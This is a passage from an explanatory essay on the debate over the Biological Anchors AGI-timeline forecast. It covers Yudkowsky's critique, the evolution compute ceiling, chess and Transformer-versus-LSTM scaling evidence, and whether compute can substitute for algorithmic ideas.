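In the dialogue, a character called Humbali argues that even if Yudkowsky's position is consistent, he should move his forecast towards Cotra's because he could be wrong. Because Yudkowsky expects AGI earlier, he puts more probability on each of the next few years than Cotra does, so his distribution has lower entropy, meaning it is less spread out. Humbali says that the less sure Yudkowsky is of himself, the more he should spread out his probability, which would move his median later, towards 2050.

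Yudkowsky replies by applying the same rule to a much later forecast. Humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so an ignorant forecaster might guess that it will take about another 50,000. That distribution is far more spread out than Cotra's, yet it implies roughly 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years. Humbali has to agree that this sounds wildly overconfident. So a distribution can have very high entropy and still imply great confidence about the next century, and the rule of spreading out probability when unsure would move Humbali's forecast well past 2050.

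Admitting that a model may be wrong can raise or lower a forecast, depending on what the forecaster would believe without the model. Suppose her model gives an 82% chance of AGI by 2050, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is worthless. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 82%, or about 57%, plus 0.3 times whatever probability she would give without the model. If she would adopt Cotra's 47%, the total is about 71%. If she would adopt the 50,000-year forecast, it stays at about 57%. If she would defer to a friend who is 95% sure of AGI by 2050, it rises to about 86%. Humbali never justifies 2050 as the fallback, except by saying that it seems natural and that the people he respects have similar views.

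Widening a forecast's range of dates tends to increase the average waiting time, because AGI can't arrive in the past but can be delayed for centuries. It doesn't have to change the median, which was the number in dispute.

Yudkowsky does make one adjustment, moving his forecast slightly later because he had noticed that events usually take longer than he expects. That experience gave him a specific reason to expect his forecast to be too early. He also says that Open Philanthropy had not argued like Humbali, and that he partly based the character on someone he had met who seemed offended that he wasn't deferring to Open Philanthropy's forecast.

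### What the estimate offers someone with another forecast

Karnofsky largely agreed about Humbali. He conceded that Cotra's report gives no positive argument against short timelines held on other grounds. His own case against them would rest mostly on the lack of strong arguments *for* them and on the burden of proof, neither of which comes from the compute calculation. The report could help rebut some short-timeline arguments that were themselves based on biology, such as the idea that a human lifetime's worth of computation should be enough, but he didn't expect Yudkowsky to care about those. Karnofsky had in mind readers who began by assuming that TAI was nowhere close.

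For those readers, the architecture objection matters a lot. Someone who considers TAI remote and gives other routes only a 10% chance by 2050 would go from 17% to 46% in the table if she raised w from 10% to 50%. Someone who gives other routes 80% would go only from 82% to 88%, so Yudkowsky could have been persuaded that giant networks might work and hardly changed his date.

How far such a person should update also depends on how good she thinks the argument is. In the 2025 discussion, one commenter argued that a weak argument should have little effect even if it is the best one available, because we would expect to see weak arguments for AGI in 2050 whether it were due then or in 2035. Another commenter thought Cotra's approach was bad but better than the others people had tried. In this commenter's view, it was more informative than asking yourself how close AGI feels and how fast the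 field is moving, so it deserved more than a small update from somebody who had little else to go on.

Yudkowsky's own forecast is harder to use. He refused to name a year, partly because he feared that any numbers he stated would be worse than his intuitions, and said only that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander wondered whether he should update towards "a black box with 'EARLY' scrawled on it". The few hints about Yudkowsky's timeline include a bet he made with the economist Bryan Caplan in 2017, at even odds and not entirely seriously, that AI would kill everyone by 2030. In 2025 a commenter inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 from the bet and a later half-joking remark, but Yudkowsky objected that his real answer had been "I don't know".

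## 2021–2023: Whether the cost of repeating evolution gives a safer ceiling

Yudkowsky could reasonably doubt that a giant neural network would ever reach human-level intelligence, because nobody had seen one do so. But evolution did reach it, so a developer with enough computing power to repeat evolution would be using a search that has succeeded at least once. This seems to answer the architecture objection. Karnofsky says that Cotra's report uses the evolution anchor mainly as an upper bound. Adam Shimi, commenting on Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky, thought that even Yudkowsky would accept such a bound, provided that the simulation captured everything that mattered.

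*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) had already set out the argument. The first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence. The second is that if it did, then producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution. The third is that computers will before long be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of the search. The conclusion is that people will be able to produce human-level AI with evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that repeatedly copy, vary and select candidate designs. Nobody in this dispute doubts the first premise, but the other two are much less secure.

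### Counting every neuron since the first

Cotra multiplies three rough numbers. Nervous systems have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any moment, based on the number of nematodes, which are mostly tiny worms. She guesses that each performs about 10^4 FLOP per second, based on a worm with some 7,500 connections between its neurons.

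10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

Large brains add little to evolution's total computation. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP per second each would perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and there have been billions of people for only a tiny part of the period. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the forecaster of about 2006 puts the total at 10^43 FLOP, a hundred times Cotra's estimate. Yudkowsky dismisses that figure as irrelevant.

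Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead. They assumed 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to include other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second with a very simple model, over a million with a realistic model of its electrical behaviour, and about 10^10 with the most detailed models. They calculate that a computer would need a speed of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second to repeat a billion years of evolution in one year, or about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total, although their inputs seem to give a lower end about a thousand times higher.

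An engineer could probably avoid much of this work. Cotra points out that the size of a wild population depends on how many animals its habitat can feed, not on what would make the search efficient, and that survival is a noisy test of ability. Shulman and Bostrom add that much of evolution's work went into things like the contest between parasites and immune systems. They think the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

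Existing AI systems also suggest that the estimate of 10^41 is far too high. By Cotra's count, AlphaStar's training used less computation than one second of evolution, so if that training were no more efficient than evolution, it should have produced something like a primitive jellyfish. She kept the estimate anyway, partly to make up for things she hadn't counted, such as the precursors of neurons.

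### The cost of a world to evolve in

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP counts only the computation done by brains. Evolution also needed oceans, weather, food, predators and bodies, which physically existed and so did not have to be computed.

Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt reviewed this and other objections in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a paper from a 2023 research mentorship. They calculate that running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for 10^16 seconds would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A simulation of the Earth's atmosphere would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both are negligible next to 10^41 FLOP, but they cover only one copy of the game or one coarse model of the weather. Cotra's population has 10^21 animals, and each needs something to sense and act on.

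One defender of the anchor made a more demanding calculation in an online discussion. It assumed that the simulation uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP per second for surroundings, less than half of what it uses for brains. That provides about 10^12 FLOP per second for every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface, roughly the power of a good graphics card. Divided equally among the worms, however, the same computation provides only about 4,000 FLOP per second for each. Allowing 10^11 FLOP per second for every worm would raise the simulation's total to 10^48 FLOP. The defender doubted that the worms mattered that much.

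The blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* proposes simulating atoms instead of focusing on brains, because natural selection changes DNA, and an animal's thoughts affect that process only by helping it survive and reproduce, as its heartbeat and digestion also do. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) instead counts how often cells have copied themselves.

| What the estimate counts | Total operations |
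|---|---|
| Nervous systems (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| Nervous systems (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 |
| Copying of cells | 10^48 |
| Copying of cells and making of RNA and proteins | about 10^50 |
| Atoms, at one FLOP per atom per second | 10^60 |

Ahuja and Schmidt noticed that the blog post gives its total as 10^70, but its factors multiply to 10^60. Even 10^60 is probably too low for that kind of simulation, because each atom's behaviour depends on the atoms around it.

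Nobody will have enough compute to simulate evolution atom by atom in any period that matters here. Shulman and Bostrom think doing so would also be wasteful. They expect an artificial environment, for example one that rewards abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes, to work better than a copy of nature. That seems plausible, but nobody has watched human-level intelligence evolve in such an environment. Each simplification lowers the ceiling but weakens the reason for trusting it, since evolution is known to have produced human-level intelligence only in the real world. Once the simulation needs little enough compute to be interesting, something like the architecture objection applies to it as well.

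Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to specify the simplest adequate world, then gave up, partly because the result would have rested on their guesses about what evolution needed rather than on what it actually took.

### An estimate from sunlight

They instead used an energy-based method that Ege Erdil, another AI forecaster, had proposed. Erdil treats the Earth as a computer that runs on about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year. The Landauer limit is the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information, and it rises with temperature. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, the Earth's sunlight would be enough for about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil lowers this by about 11 orders of magnitude because the Earth is a hundred times warmer than that, one FLOP takes many erasures, real systems operate far from the limit, and most sunlight doesn't contribute to evolution.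 The result is 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replace the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human being. They divide the brain's FLOP per second by the energy the whole body uses per second to get FLOP per joule. They assume that people get more computation out of a joule than the Earth does on average, so applying the human rate to the Earth's energy should give an upper bound. Their answer is 1.79 × 10^40 FLOP, about a sixth of Cotra's figure, although their results table lists 1.67 × 10^40. Using only the brain's share of the body's energy gives about 6 × 10^40.

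The assumption about efficiency is reasonable, but the result is hard to reproduce. A body that uses 100 watts to support a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, a billion years of sunlight would give about 4 × 10^46 FLOP, about two million times their answer. They may have left out energy that never reaches an animal, but they don't explain this in the text of their draft. Without that reduction, their ceiling would be well above Cotra's.

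Ahuja and Schmidt's method also depends on the brain's speed, for which they cite estimates from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. It gives an upper limit on how much computing animals could have done, which is a useful check on Cotra's count but doesn't limit how much computing it would take to repeat evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself, and they say that their conversion of energy into FLOP "might be fundamentally flawed".

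### One success may hide many failures

If intelligent life evolves on only one in a thousand planets like Earth, everyone who asks how it evolved will still be living on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, and it means that 10^41 FLOP might be enough for only one attempt, with no guarantee of success. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a developer should expect to need about a thousand attempts, or 10^44 FLOP. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) acknowledges that its estimate of the computation time leaves out the possibility that nature "was simply lucky".

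Shulman and Bostrom consider a much more extreme case, in which only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence. Whether our existence is evidence against this depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that you should favour hypotheses under which more observers like you exist.

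They illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. With self-sampling alone, heads is a hundred times as likely as tails, because everybody would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% would be after tails. Adding self-indication makes the odds even, because it favors tails by the same factor for creating a hundred times as many people.

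Self-indication makes it almost impossible to believe that intelligence evolved through extreme luck, because far more observers exist if intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. With self-sampling alone, our existence isn't evidence either way, so we have to look at events that weren't necessary for us to exist.

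Several groups of animals evolved intelligence separately, so the path from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals probably didn't require extraordinary luck. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also developed their abilities separately from us. But all these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and neurons may have been very unlikely to evolve. We also don't know whether an octopus's kind of intelligence could develop into ours.

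The timing of evolution also suggests that it passed only a few steps so hard that most planets would never complete them, probably fewer than eight. Imagine that people have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and that we hear only about those who succeed. When they do, all the hard locks seem to take about the same time, whether one would take ten hours or a million years on average. The time left at the end is also about as long as each hard lock took. Earth probably had about a billion habitable years left when people appeared, which suggests that each hard step took about a billion years and that Earth's history had room for only a few.

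Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument", and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats this conclusion. But their conclusion is about whether human-level AI is feasible, and it is less useful for estimating how much compute repeating evolution would take. The timing of evolution on Earth limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty, and a single step with a one-in-a-billion chance would be enough to make the 10^41 estimate far too low.

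Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's estimate of the correction as at most six orders of magnitude. The correction can be this small even if, as in the model Erdil used, an expanding civilisation starts on only one planet in 10^20, because a developer could simulate one planet for longer instead of simulating 10^20 planets. The chance of completing n hard steps grows with roughly the nth power of the time available, so with six steps, running one planet for about 2,000 times as long has the same effect as simulating 10^20 planets. That adds just over three orders of magnitude, while with three hard steps it would add nearly seven. Erdil also argues that no correction is necessary if the abilities that matter all appeared within the last ten million years, because hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart.

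### What a remote ceiling says about the coming decades

Even if 10^41 FLOP were enough, the ceiling would be decades away. In Cotra's model, the evolution anchor alone doesn't reach a 50% chance of affordable TAI until around 2090, and the chance stays near 50% because she expects chips and algorithms to improve little after that. An error of six orders of magnitude in the 10^41 estimate would hardly change her overall median. It would matter more to someone who, like Karnofsky, argues for TAI by 2100 partly on the grounds that developers could repeat evolution by then.

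A critic in the comments on Karnofsky's reply asked what anyone could conclude from a number like 10^43. Another commenter calculated that, at 6 billion operations per joule, a computer running on the Sun's entire output would need over three months to perform that many operations. The critic thought AGI would obviously come before such a machine, and doubted that anybody's argument would change if the figure were 10^60.

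Christiano answered that it would. Suppose we know only that 10^23 FLOP is too little for AGI and that 10^43 is enough. A reasonable first guess is to spread the probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude between them, which gives 5% to each. If the range covered 40 orders of magnitude, each would get 2.5%. The table applies his rule to three ceilings, the second of which allows for Erdil's largest correction.

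| Ceiling | Orders of magnitude above 10^23 | Chance for each | Chance that the next six are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^43 | 20 | 5% | 30% |
| 10^49 | 26 | 3.8% | 23% |
| 10^60 | 37 | 2.7% | 16% |

So the ceiling affects the near-term forecast, but the forecast is fairly tolerant of errors in it. Raising the ceiling by 17 orders of magnitude cuts the figures in the last column by only about half. This tolerance comes mostly from spreading the probability evenly, a choice that reflects ignorance and has no support from biology. Direct evidence about how neural networks improve would be a better basis. The percentages also assume that the ceiling is certain. If there is a 30% chance that even 10^43 FLOP would not be enough, all the figures in the first row must be multiplied by 0.7.

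The critic objected that the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI from the next four orders of magnitude, even though brute-force evolution could achieve almost nothing with so little computation. Christiano replied that he meant AGI by any method, which seems right, since the ceiling applies to whichever method needs the least computation. He also said that a very slow algorithm is often a sign that a problem is solvable, and that reductions such as from 10^40 to 10^30 steps are routine. The critic could easily think of problems where no such reduction exists. Both kinds of problem are common, so Christiano's argument about slow algorithms supports little more than a first guess.

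Kokotajlo argued that a ceiling can matter even if nobody will ever reach it. If every country banned AI experiments with more than ten times today's largest amount of compute, and somebody then proved that a hundred times would be enough for human-level AI, we should expect human-level AI sooner than we did before the proof. If a hundred times is enough, ten times may be too, or may become enough after a decade of research.

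The critic accepted this for a factor of ten, since programmers often cut an existing method's compute by that much. Reductions of many orders of magnitude usually come from a completely different method, and the compute the old method needed is then not much of a guide to what the new one needs. Kokotajlo didn't think the size of the gap affected his point. But it does affect how strong the evidence is, because a decade of ordinary research could plausibly cut the compute needed by a factor of ten but not by a factor of 10^15.

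He is right, though, that a ceiling rules out the values above it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that 10^30 FLOP is enough for AGI and a 30% chance that 10^43 is not enough. If she learns only that some method works with 10^43 or less, she should drop the 30% to zero and raise the other probabilities in proportion. Her 20% becomes 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%.

The critic's last objection was that neural networks could stop improving and never reach AGI, whatever evolution can do. The forecaster would therefore be learning only that *evolution* works with 10^43 FLOP. If her 20% comes entirely from neural networks, and their success is independent of evolution's, it should stay at 20%. Complete independence seems unlikely, because natural selection and gradient descent both proceed by small improvements, and a gradual path to intelligence for one makes a gradual path for the other more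 likely. She should therefore raise her 20% somewhat, but she can't work out how much from the size of the evolution estimate.

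## 2021–2025: Whether more compute can make up for missing ideas

Cotra's median of about 3 × 10^34 FLOP is for 2020 methods, and developers will probably be using other methods by the time they can afford that much computation. The figure can still serve as an upper limit if computation can substitute for ideas, meaning that present methods could do whatever future methods will do, given a larger but finite amount of computation. New ideas would then reduce the computation needed for TAI, and a shortage of them would make TAI more expensive but not impossible.

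An upper limit on the compute needed for transformative AI is useful only if someone could afford that much compute. A program that knew only the rules of Go could play perfectly by searching every possible game, but there are far more Go positions than atoms in the observable universe. Cotra's model makes the more specific assumption that new ideas reduce the need for compute at a fairly steady rate, with better methods halving the requirement every two to three years.

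### Yudkowsky's two tests

If that exchange rate held in the past, more compute should be able to replace a few years of research. Yudkowsky gives two examples in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. A network that predates the Transformer should be able to match OpenAI's 2019 language model, GPT-2, with about twice GPT-2's training compute. A program using only 2006 methods should be able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

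These multiples come from counting Cotra's halvings backwards. Two years is a little less than one halving, and ten years is about three or four. Going back from 2021 to 2006 gives a factor of about 50. Yudkowsky argues that this implies anything deep learning could do in 2021 should have been possible with the methods that came before it and fifty times the computation, a conclusion he plainly doesn't believe.

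His reason is that researchers in 2006 had no good way to use the extra computation. Wider neural networks didn't help much, and deeper ones didn't work. His example is the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films. The leading entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models from about half a dozen families. A modern programmer might train one much larger model instead, but nobody then knew how to make a larger model better. AlphaGo relied on what researchers learned later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, and it played better with the networks than without them.

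Both tests challenge the assumption of a steady exchange rate between compute and ideas more than the basic premise that compute can make up for missing ideas. If 2006 methods needed 10,000 times AlphaGo's compute, they would fail the Go test badly, but the compute required would still be finite. The GPT-2 test covers two years that include the invention of the Transformer, probably the largest single improvement of the decade, so an average rate that is right over twenty years can be badly wrong for that period.

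### A limited range for each method

Mark Xu, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a model in the comments that allows for both Yudkowsky's examples and a fairly smooth trend. In his model, each algorithm has an "effective compute regime", a range over which more compute keeps improving it. Beyond that range, the returns fall off steeply. Within an old algorithm's range, a new one may be only modestly better, perhaps by the equivalent of ten times as much compute. New algorithms matter mainly because their range extends further.

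Suppose an old method gains one point for every tenfold increase in compute up to 10^22 FLOP, then stops improving. A new method needs a third as much compute for the same score and keeps improving up to 10^28 FLOP.

| Score | Old method | New method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10^18 FLOP | 3 × 10^17 FLOP | 3 times |
| 22 | 10^22 FLOP | 3 × 10^21 FLOP | 3 times |
| 25 | Never reaches it | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | No finite figure |

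Somebody who compared the two methods at 10^20 FLOP would call the new one a minor improvement.

In a remark quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, says that in about 2011 he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. After GPT-3, he says, he would have known exactly what to do with it, because a larger version of the same model would be better at a wide range of tasks. He adds that this may not last forever.

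Xu thought a forecaster could still use Cotra's framework by estimating how many "2020-equivalent" FLOP TAI needs, and then how many of those one FLOP is worth with each later year's methods. Current methods will hit diminishing returns, but the conversion still works if their successors arrive on schedule and are better by a predictable ratio. Xu conceded that the first estimate might be as worthless as one in watts.

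Vanessa Kosoy asked what a 2020-equivalent FLOP could mean once 2020 methods had stopped improving. In the table, a score of 25 corresponds to 10^25 old-method FLOP only if we extend the old method's line past the point where it stops. Kosoy saw no reason for the relation between compute and performance to stay the same across very different algorithms. Even if it did, we would need a scale to measure the performance TAI requires, something like a chess rating for real life, and Cotra's neural-network anchors don't use one.

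Kokotajlo answered that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough. Kosoy replied that she hadn't asked how much, but what the quantity meant.

Davidson's definition gives the compute requirement a meaning, because his imagined experts of 2020 could change the design if every existing one stalled. But nobody can measure how much computation they would need, and they might fail however much they had, in which case there is no finite requirement. Kosoy's objection therefore makes any particular number much harder to justify, though it doesn't invalidate the definition.

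Kosoy also used Xu's model to set a condition for treating biological compute as an upper bound. Researchers must soon find the best algorithm for whatever compute they have, where "best" means the best in some wide class of algorithms that researchers almost never get outside. Evolution must not have found an algorithm outside that class either.

Cotra puts most of her probability on the amount of computation needed to train a brain-sized network with modern methods, which biology never did. Kosoy couldn't see how Xu's model justified using that amount. If modern methods soon hit diminishing returns, their successors may need a very different amount of computation for a network of the same size. Kosoy's condition supports an upper limit based on what biology did, but Cotra's main anchors also depend on how modern training behaves at a scale nobody has tried.

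### Chess gives two answers

Old chess programs still run, so researchers can test directly how well computation makes up for missing ideas. They can also compare programs on one scale, the Elo rating. A player rated 400 Elo above an opponent should score about ten times as many points.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a researcher writing as Hippke estimated that Stockfish, a leading modern chess program, could have matched Deep Blue on a desktop chip from 1994. Deep Blue was the IBM supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. By this estimate, better software saved about two orders of magnitude of compute, or ten years of waiting for faster hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) gives Stockfish 8 a rating of about 3,400 under tournament conditions and about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 desktop.

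Christiano also wanted the reverse experiment. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he suggested using Fritz, the 1995 world computer chess champion, as the old program. Hippke responded with *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), and Christiano summarised the results in the discussion of Yudkowsky's dialogue.

A team with modern software could have matched the 1995 champion while spending about 50 times less on computing. A team with modern hardware instead could have cut that spending by a factor of far more than 1,000. By this measure, hardware progress looks several times as important as software progress. But software looks far more important if the target is the playing strength of 2015, because old programs can hardly use enough computation to reach it.

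Both results are correct. When each program's rating is plotted against compute, both curves flatten as compute grows, but the old program's curve flattens earlier and at a lower rating. The horizontal distance between the curves shows how many times as much compute the old program needs to reach the same rating, which is the saving from new software. At the 1995 champion's rating, the old program needs about 50 times as much. This factor grows as the old program's curve levels off, and it is undefined at ratings the old program never reaches.

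Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, offered a rough formula for this. Suppose ratings grow with the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, plus a steady contribution from software. If compute grows exponentially with time t, then, ignoring all constants,

rating = log(t) + t

and the rating improves at a rate of 1/t + 1. The first term comes from hardware and the second from software. Hardware contributes more until t = 1, and software contributes more afterwards. Steiner was guessing at the shape of the curve, but the formula shows how a forecaster could look at an early period, correctly conclude that hardware was driving progress, and be wrong about the next one.

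A forecaster in 1995 who asked how much computation the chess program Fritz would need to play at the standard of 2015 would have got an enormous number or none at all. More compute couldn't replace the missing ideas, so the forecast would have had no upper limit. This didn't delay the result, because people had twenty years to write better software.

### Shulman's case for hardware

Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on compute in the same discussion. He pointed out that over the history of AI, computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few. More computing power also improves the software, because researchers can run more experiments, refine how a chess program evaluates positions, and adopt algorithms that would be useless on a small machine. He concluded that hardware accounted for more of the progress than labour did,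 and that a forecaster should model compute, labour and time, with the most care given to compute.

Kosoy objected that algorithms can improve even when the amount of labour stays constant, because a hundred researchers working for thirty years accumulate ideas. She asked whether Shulman really thought that the search methods of older chess programs could match AlphaGo at Go with a reasonable amount of extra compute, or that Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 however far it was scaled up.

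Shulman agreed that when two inputs always rise together, we can't tell which matters more. He relied instead on cases where the two can be separated, such as the chess experiments and the sudden availability of graphics chips for AI research. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) also supports his view, attributing 49% to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration to computing power. It also finds that steady improvement took exponentially growing computation, so the returns were poor even where hardware accounted for most of the improvement.

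Percentages like these may count progress as coming from hardware when it came from ideas that arrived at the same time. Shulman would attribute many of those ideas to better hardware, and he noted that new algorithms often work badly on old machines. Steiner replied that modern Stockfish beats historical programs on equal hardware, except on computers too old to have the memory to load Stockfish. He agreed that people adapt software to the hardware they have, but he thought software advances could still change the amount of hardware needed for AGI by more than 20 orders of magnitude and be much harder to predict than hardware advances.

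If Shulman is right that ideas tend to follow hardware, Cotra's date is easier to defend as a latest likely date. Her exact methods might stall, but by the time a developer could afford 10^34 FLOP, researchers would have spent years working with 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP and would probably have found methods suited to that scale. This argument relies on a prediction that the missing ideas will be found, not on the substitution premise, and Kosoy's doubts about GPT-3's predecessors don't apply to it. Its weakness is that nobody knows how long a particular idea will take to find.

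### Transformers against LSTMs

Jacob Cannell, who agreed with Shulman about hardware, thought that the important advances in algorithms change the shape of the scaling curve instead of saving the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small Transformer and LSTM language models. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one step at a time and carries a memory forward. They trained the models, which had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

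They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better. Some of it is irreducible because text is partly unpredictable, and they set that part at 1.9. The rest fell with training compute C according to

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

with α = 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The difference looks small, but it means that halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute for the Transformer and about 31,000 times as much for the LSTM. The LSTM therefore falls further behind as the models get better.

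| Point of comparison | How much more compute the LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| Reducible loss of 3.4 | 7.9 times |
| Reducible loss of 2.5 | 29 times |
| Scale of 2017 training runs | About 77 times |
| Scale of 2023 training runs, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 352 times |

The last row is for a Transformer trained on early advice about how to divide compute between a larger network and more data. Following later advice, known as Chinchilla scaling, reduces the compute needed by another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct up to 2023, measured in orders of magnitude. Most of the other improvements they tested each saved less than a factor of two. Removing several of the Transformer's later refinements together hardly changed its α, so those refinements save about the same proportion of compute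 at any scale.

The figure for 2023 comes from extending the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two values of α is 25% larger or smaller, the total gain from all the improvements could be from 485 to about 36,000 times, compared with the central estimate of 3,360. That range assumes the lines are right at 10^16 FLOP, and it is much wider otherwise. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The slightly lower figures that Ho cites seem to come from an earlier version of the experiment.

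Yudkowsky's GPT-2 test comes out much as he expected. GPT-2 dates from 2019, between the last two rows, so a plain LSTM would probably have needed something like a hundred times its compute, rather than twice. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues compared 103 published Transformers with 127 other published models. They put the Transformer's advantage at about 7 times, which is still well above twice and equals nearly two years of progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure of 60 from the same work.

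However, this test doesn't refute the basic premise that more compute can make up for missing ideas. The LSTM kept improving across the range Gundlach and colleagues tried, and it needed a large but finite amount of extra compute to match the Transformer. Nobody seems to have run the Go test.

### Later work on gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts, the technique Yudkowsky had used as an example, reduces the compute needed by a fixed factor of about two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later results in which the saving is larger and grows with compute. The saving is a factor of 7 for a run of 10^22 FLOP in one, and a factor of 20 for a run of 10^20 FLOP in the other. The two estimates conflict, but both suggest that even more of the past progress depended on scale than Gundlach and colleagues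 found.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, may behave the same way. A small model that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from. Forethought considers this likely but says nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a similar division. Three improvements that don't depend on scale together cut the compute needed for a small model by a factor of about 3.5, while improvements that need a lot of compute can cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more.

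In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of training text from the same years. They trained each combination with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of only 3.7. But they thought the newer designs were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. That fits Xu's model well, and it means an experiment at 10^19 FLOP would miss most of the benefit of newer designs.

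Their work also suggests another limit to what more compute can make up for. The text collection from 2019 contained only about 9 billion tokens. A developer with only that text could buy more compute and train on it repeatedly, but would soon gain little from doing so. More compute would not have replaced the work of collecting and filtering more of the internet.

### What a growing gain does to a ceiling

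Suppose the next major design improves on the Transformer in the same way that the early Transformer improved on the LSTM. Extending Gundlach and colleagues' fitted lines far beyond the range they tested gives these savings.

| Requirement with the old method | Requirement with the new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 5 × 10^19 FLOP | About 200 times |
| 10^28 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | About 7,000 times |
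| 10^34 FLOP | 5 × 10^28 FLOP | About 200,000 times |

A 200,000-fold reduction would take about 44 years of steady halving at Cotra's rate. This is only an illustration, but it shows why a requirement calculated from old methods can be far too high and still be a valid ceiling. The larger the requirement, the more a change like this would lower it. Someone who believes the old method keeps improving therefore has good reason to treat Cotra's figure as both an upper bound and an estimate that errs on the high side.

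The effect on the date is less clear, because measured progress depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but stays twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, because they assume a fixed saving. Cotra's requirement starts from 2020 methods, which already include the Transformer. If a forecaster lowers it at a rate measured from older designs, she may count gains already included in that starting point, which would make her latest likely date too early.

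Gains from better methods can keep growing only if compute budgets grow too. Forethought describes the available improvements as separate pools that researchers can explore only when they have enough compute. If budgets stalled at 10^28 FLOP, developers couldn't do larger runs and might never discover the methods that work best at 10^32 FLOP. An estimate of the latest likely date has to allow for both losses together.

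More compute can't make up for missing ideas if the old method levels off. Gundlach and colleagues note that the gain from a new algorithm can then be undefined, since the old one would informally need "infinite" compute to match it. Their LSTMs didn't level off on text prediction, but the playing strength of old chess programs nearly did, and nobody knows which case is the better guide to TAI. Even a very low loss on text prediction might not be enough for a model to do science or run a company.

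Testing whether an old method has stopped improving or is only improving more slowly is also expensive. Somebody would have to run it at the scale of the new one, and a developer with a better method has little reason to pay for that.

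## 2022–2025: Later compute estimates and how their authors read them

After 2020, forecasters who wanted to improve on Cotra's report either put new numbers into her model or looked for another way to estimate the compute requirement. They also had to decide how to treat the factors their calculations left out.

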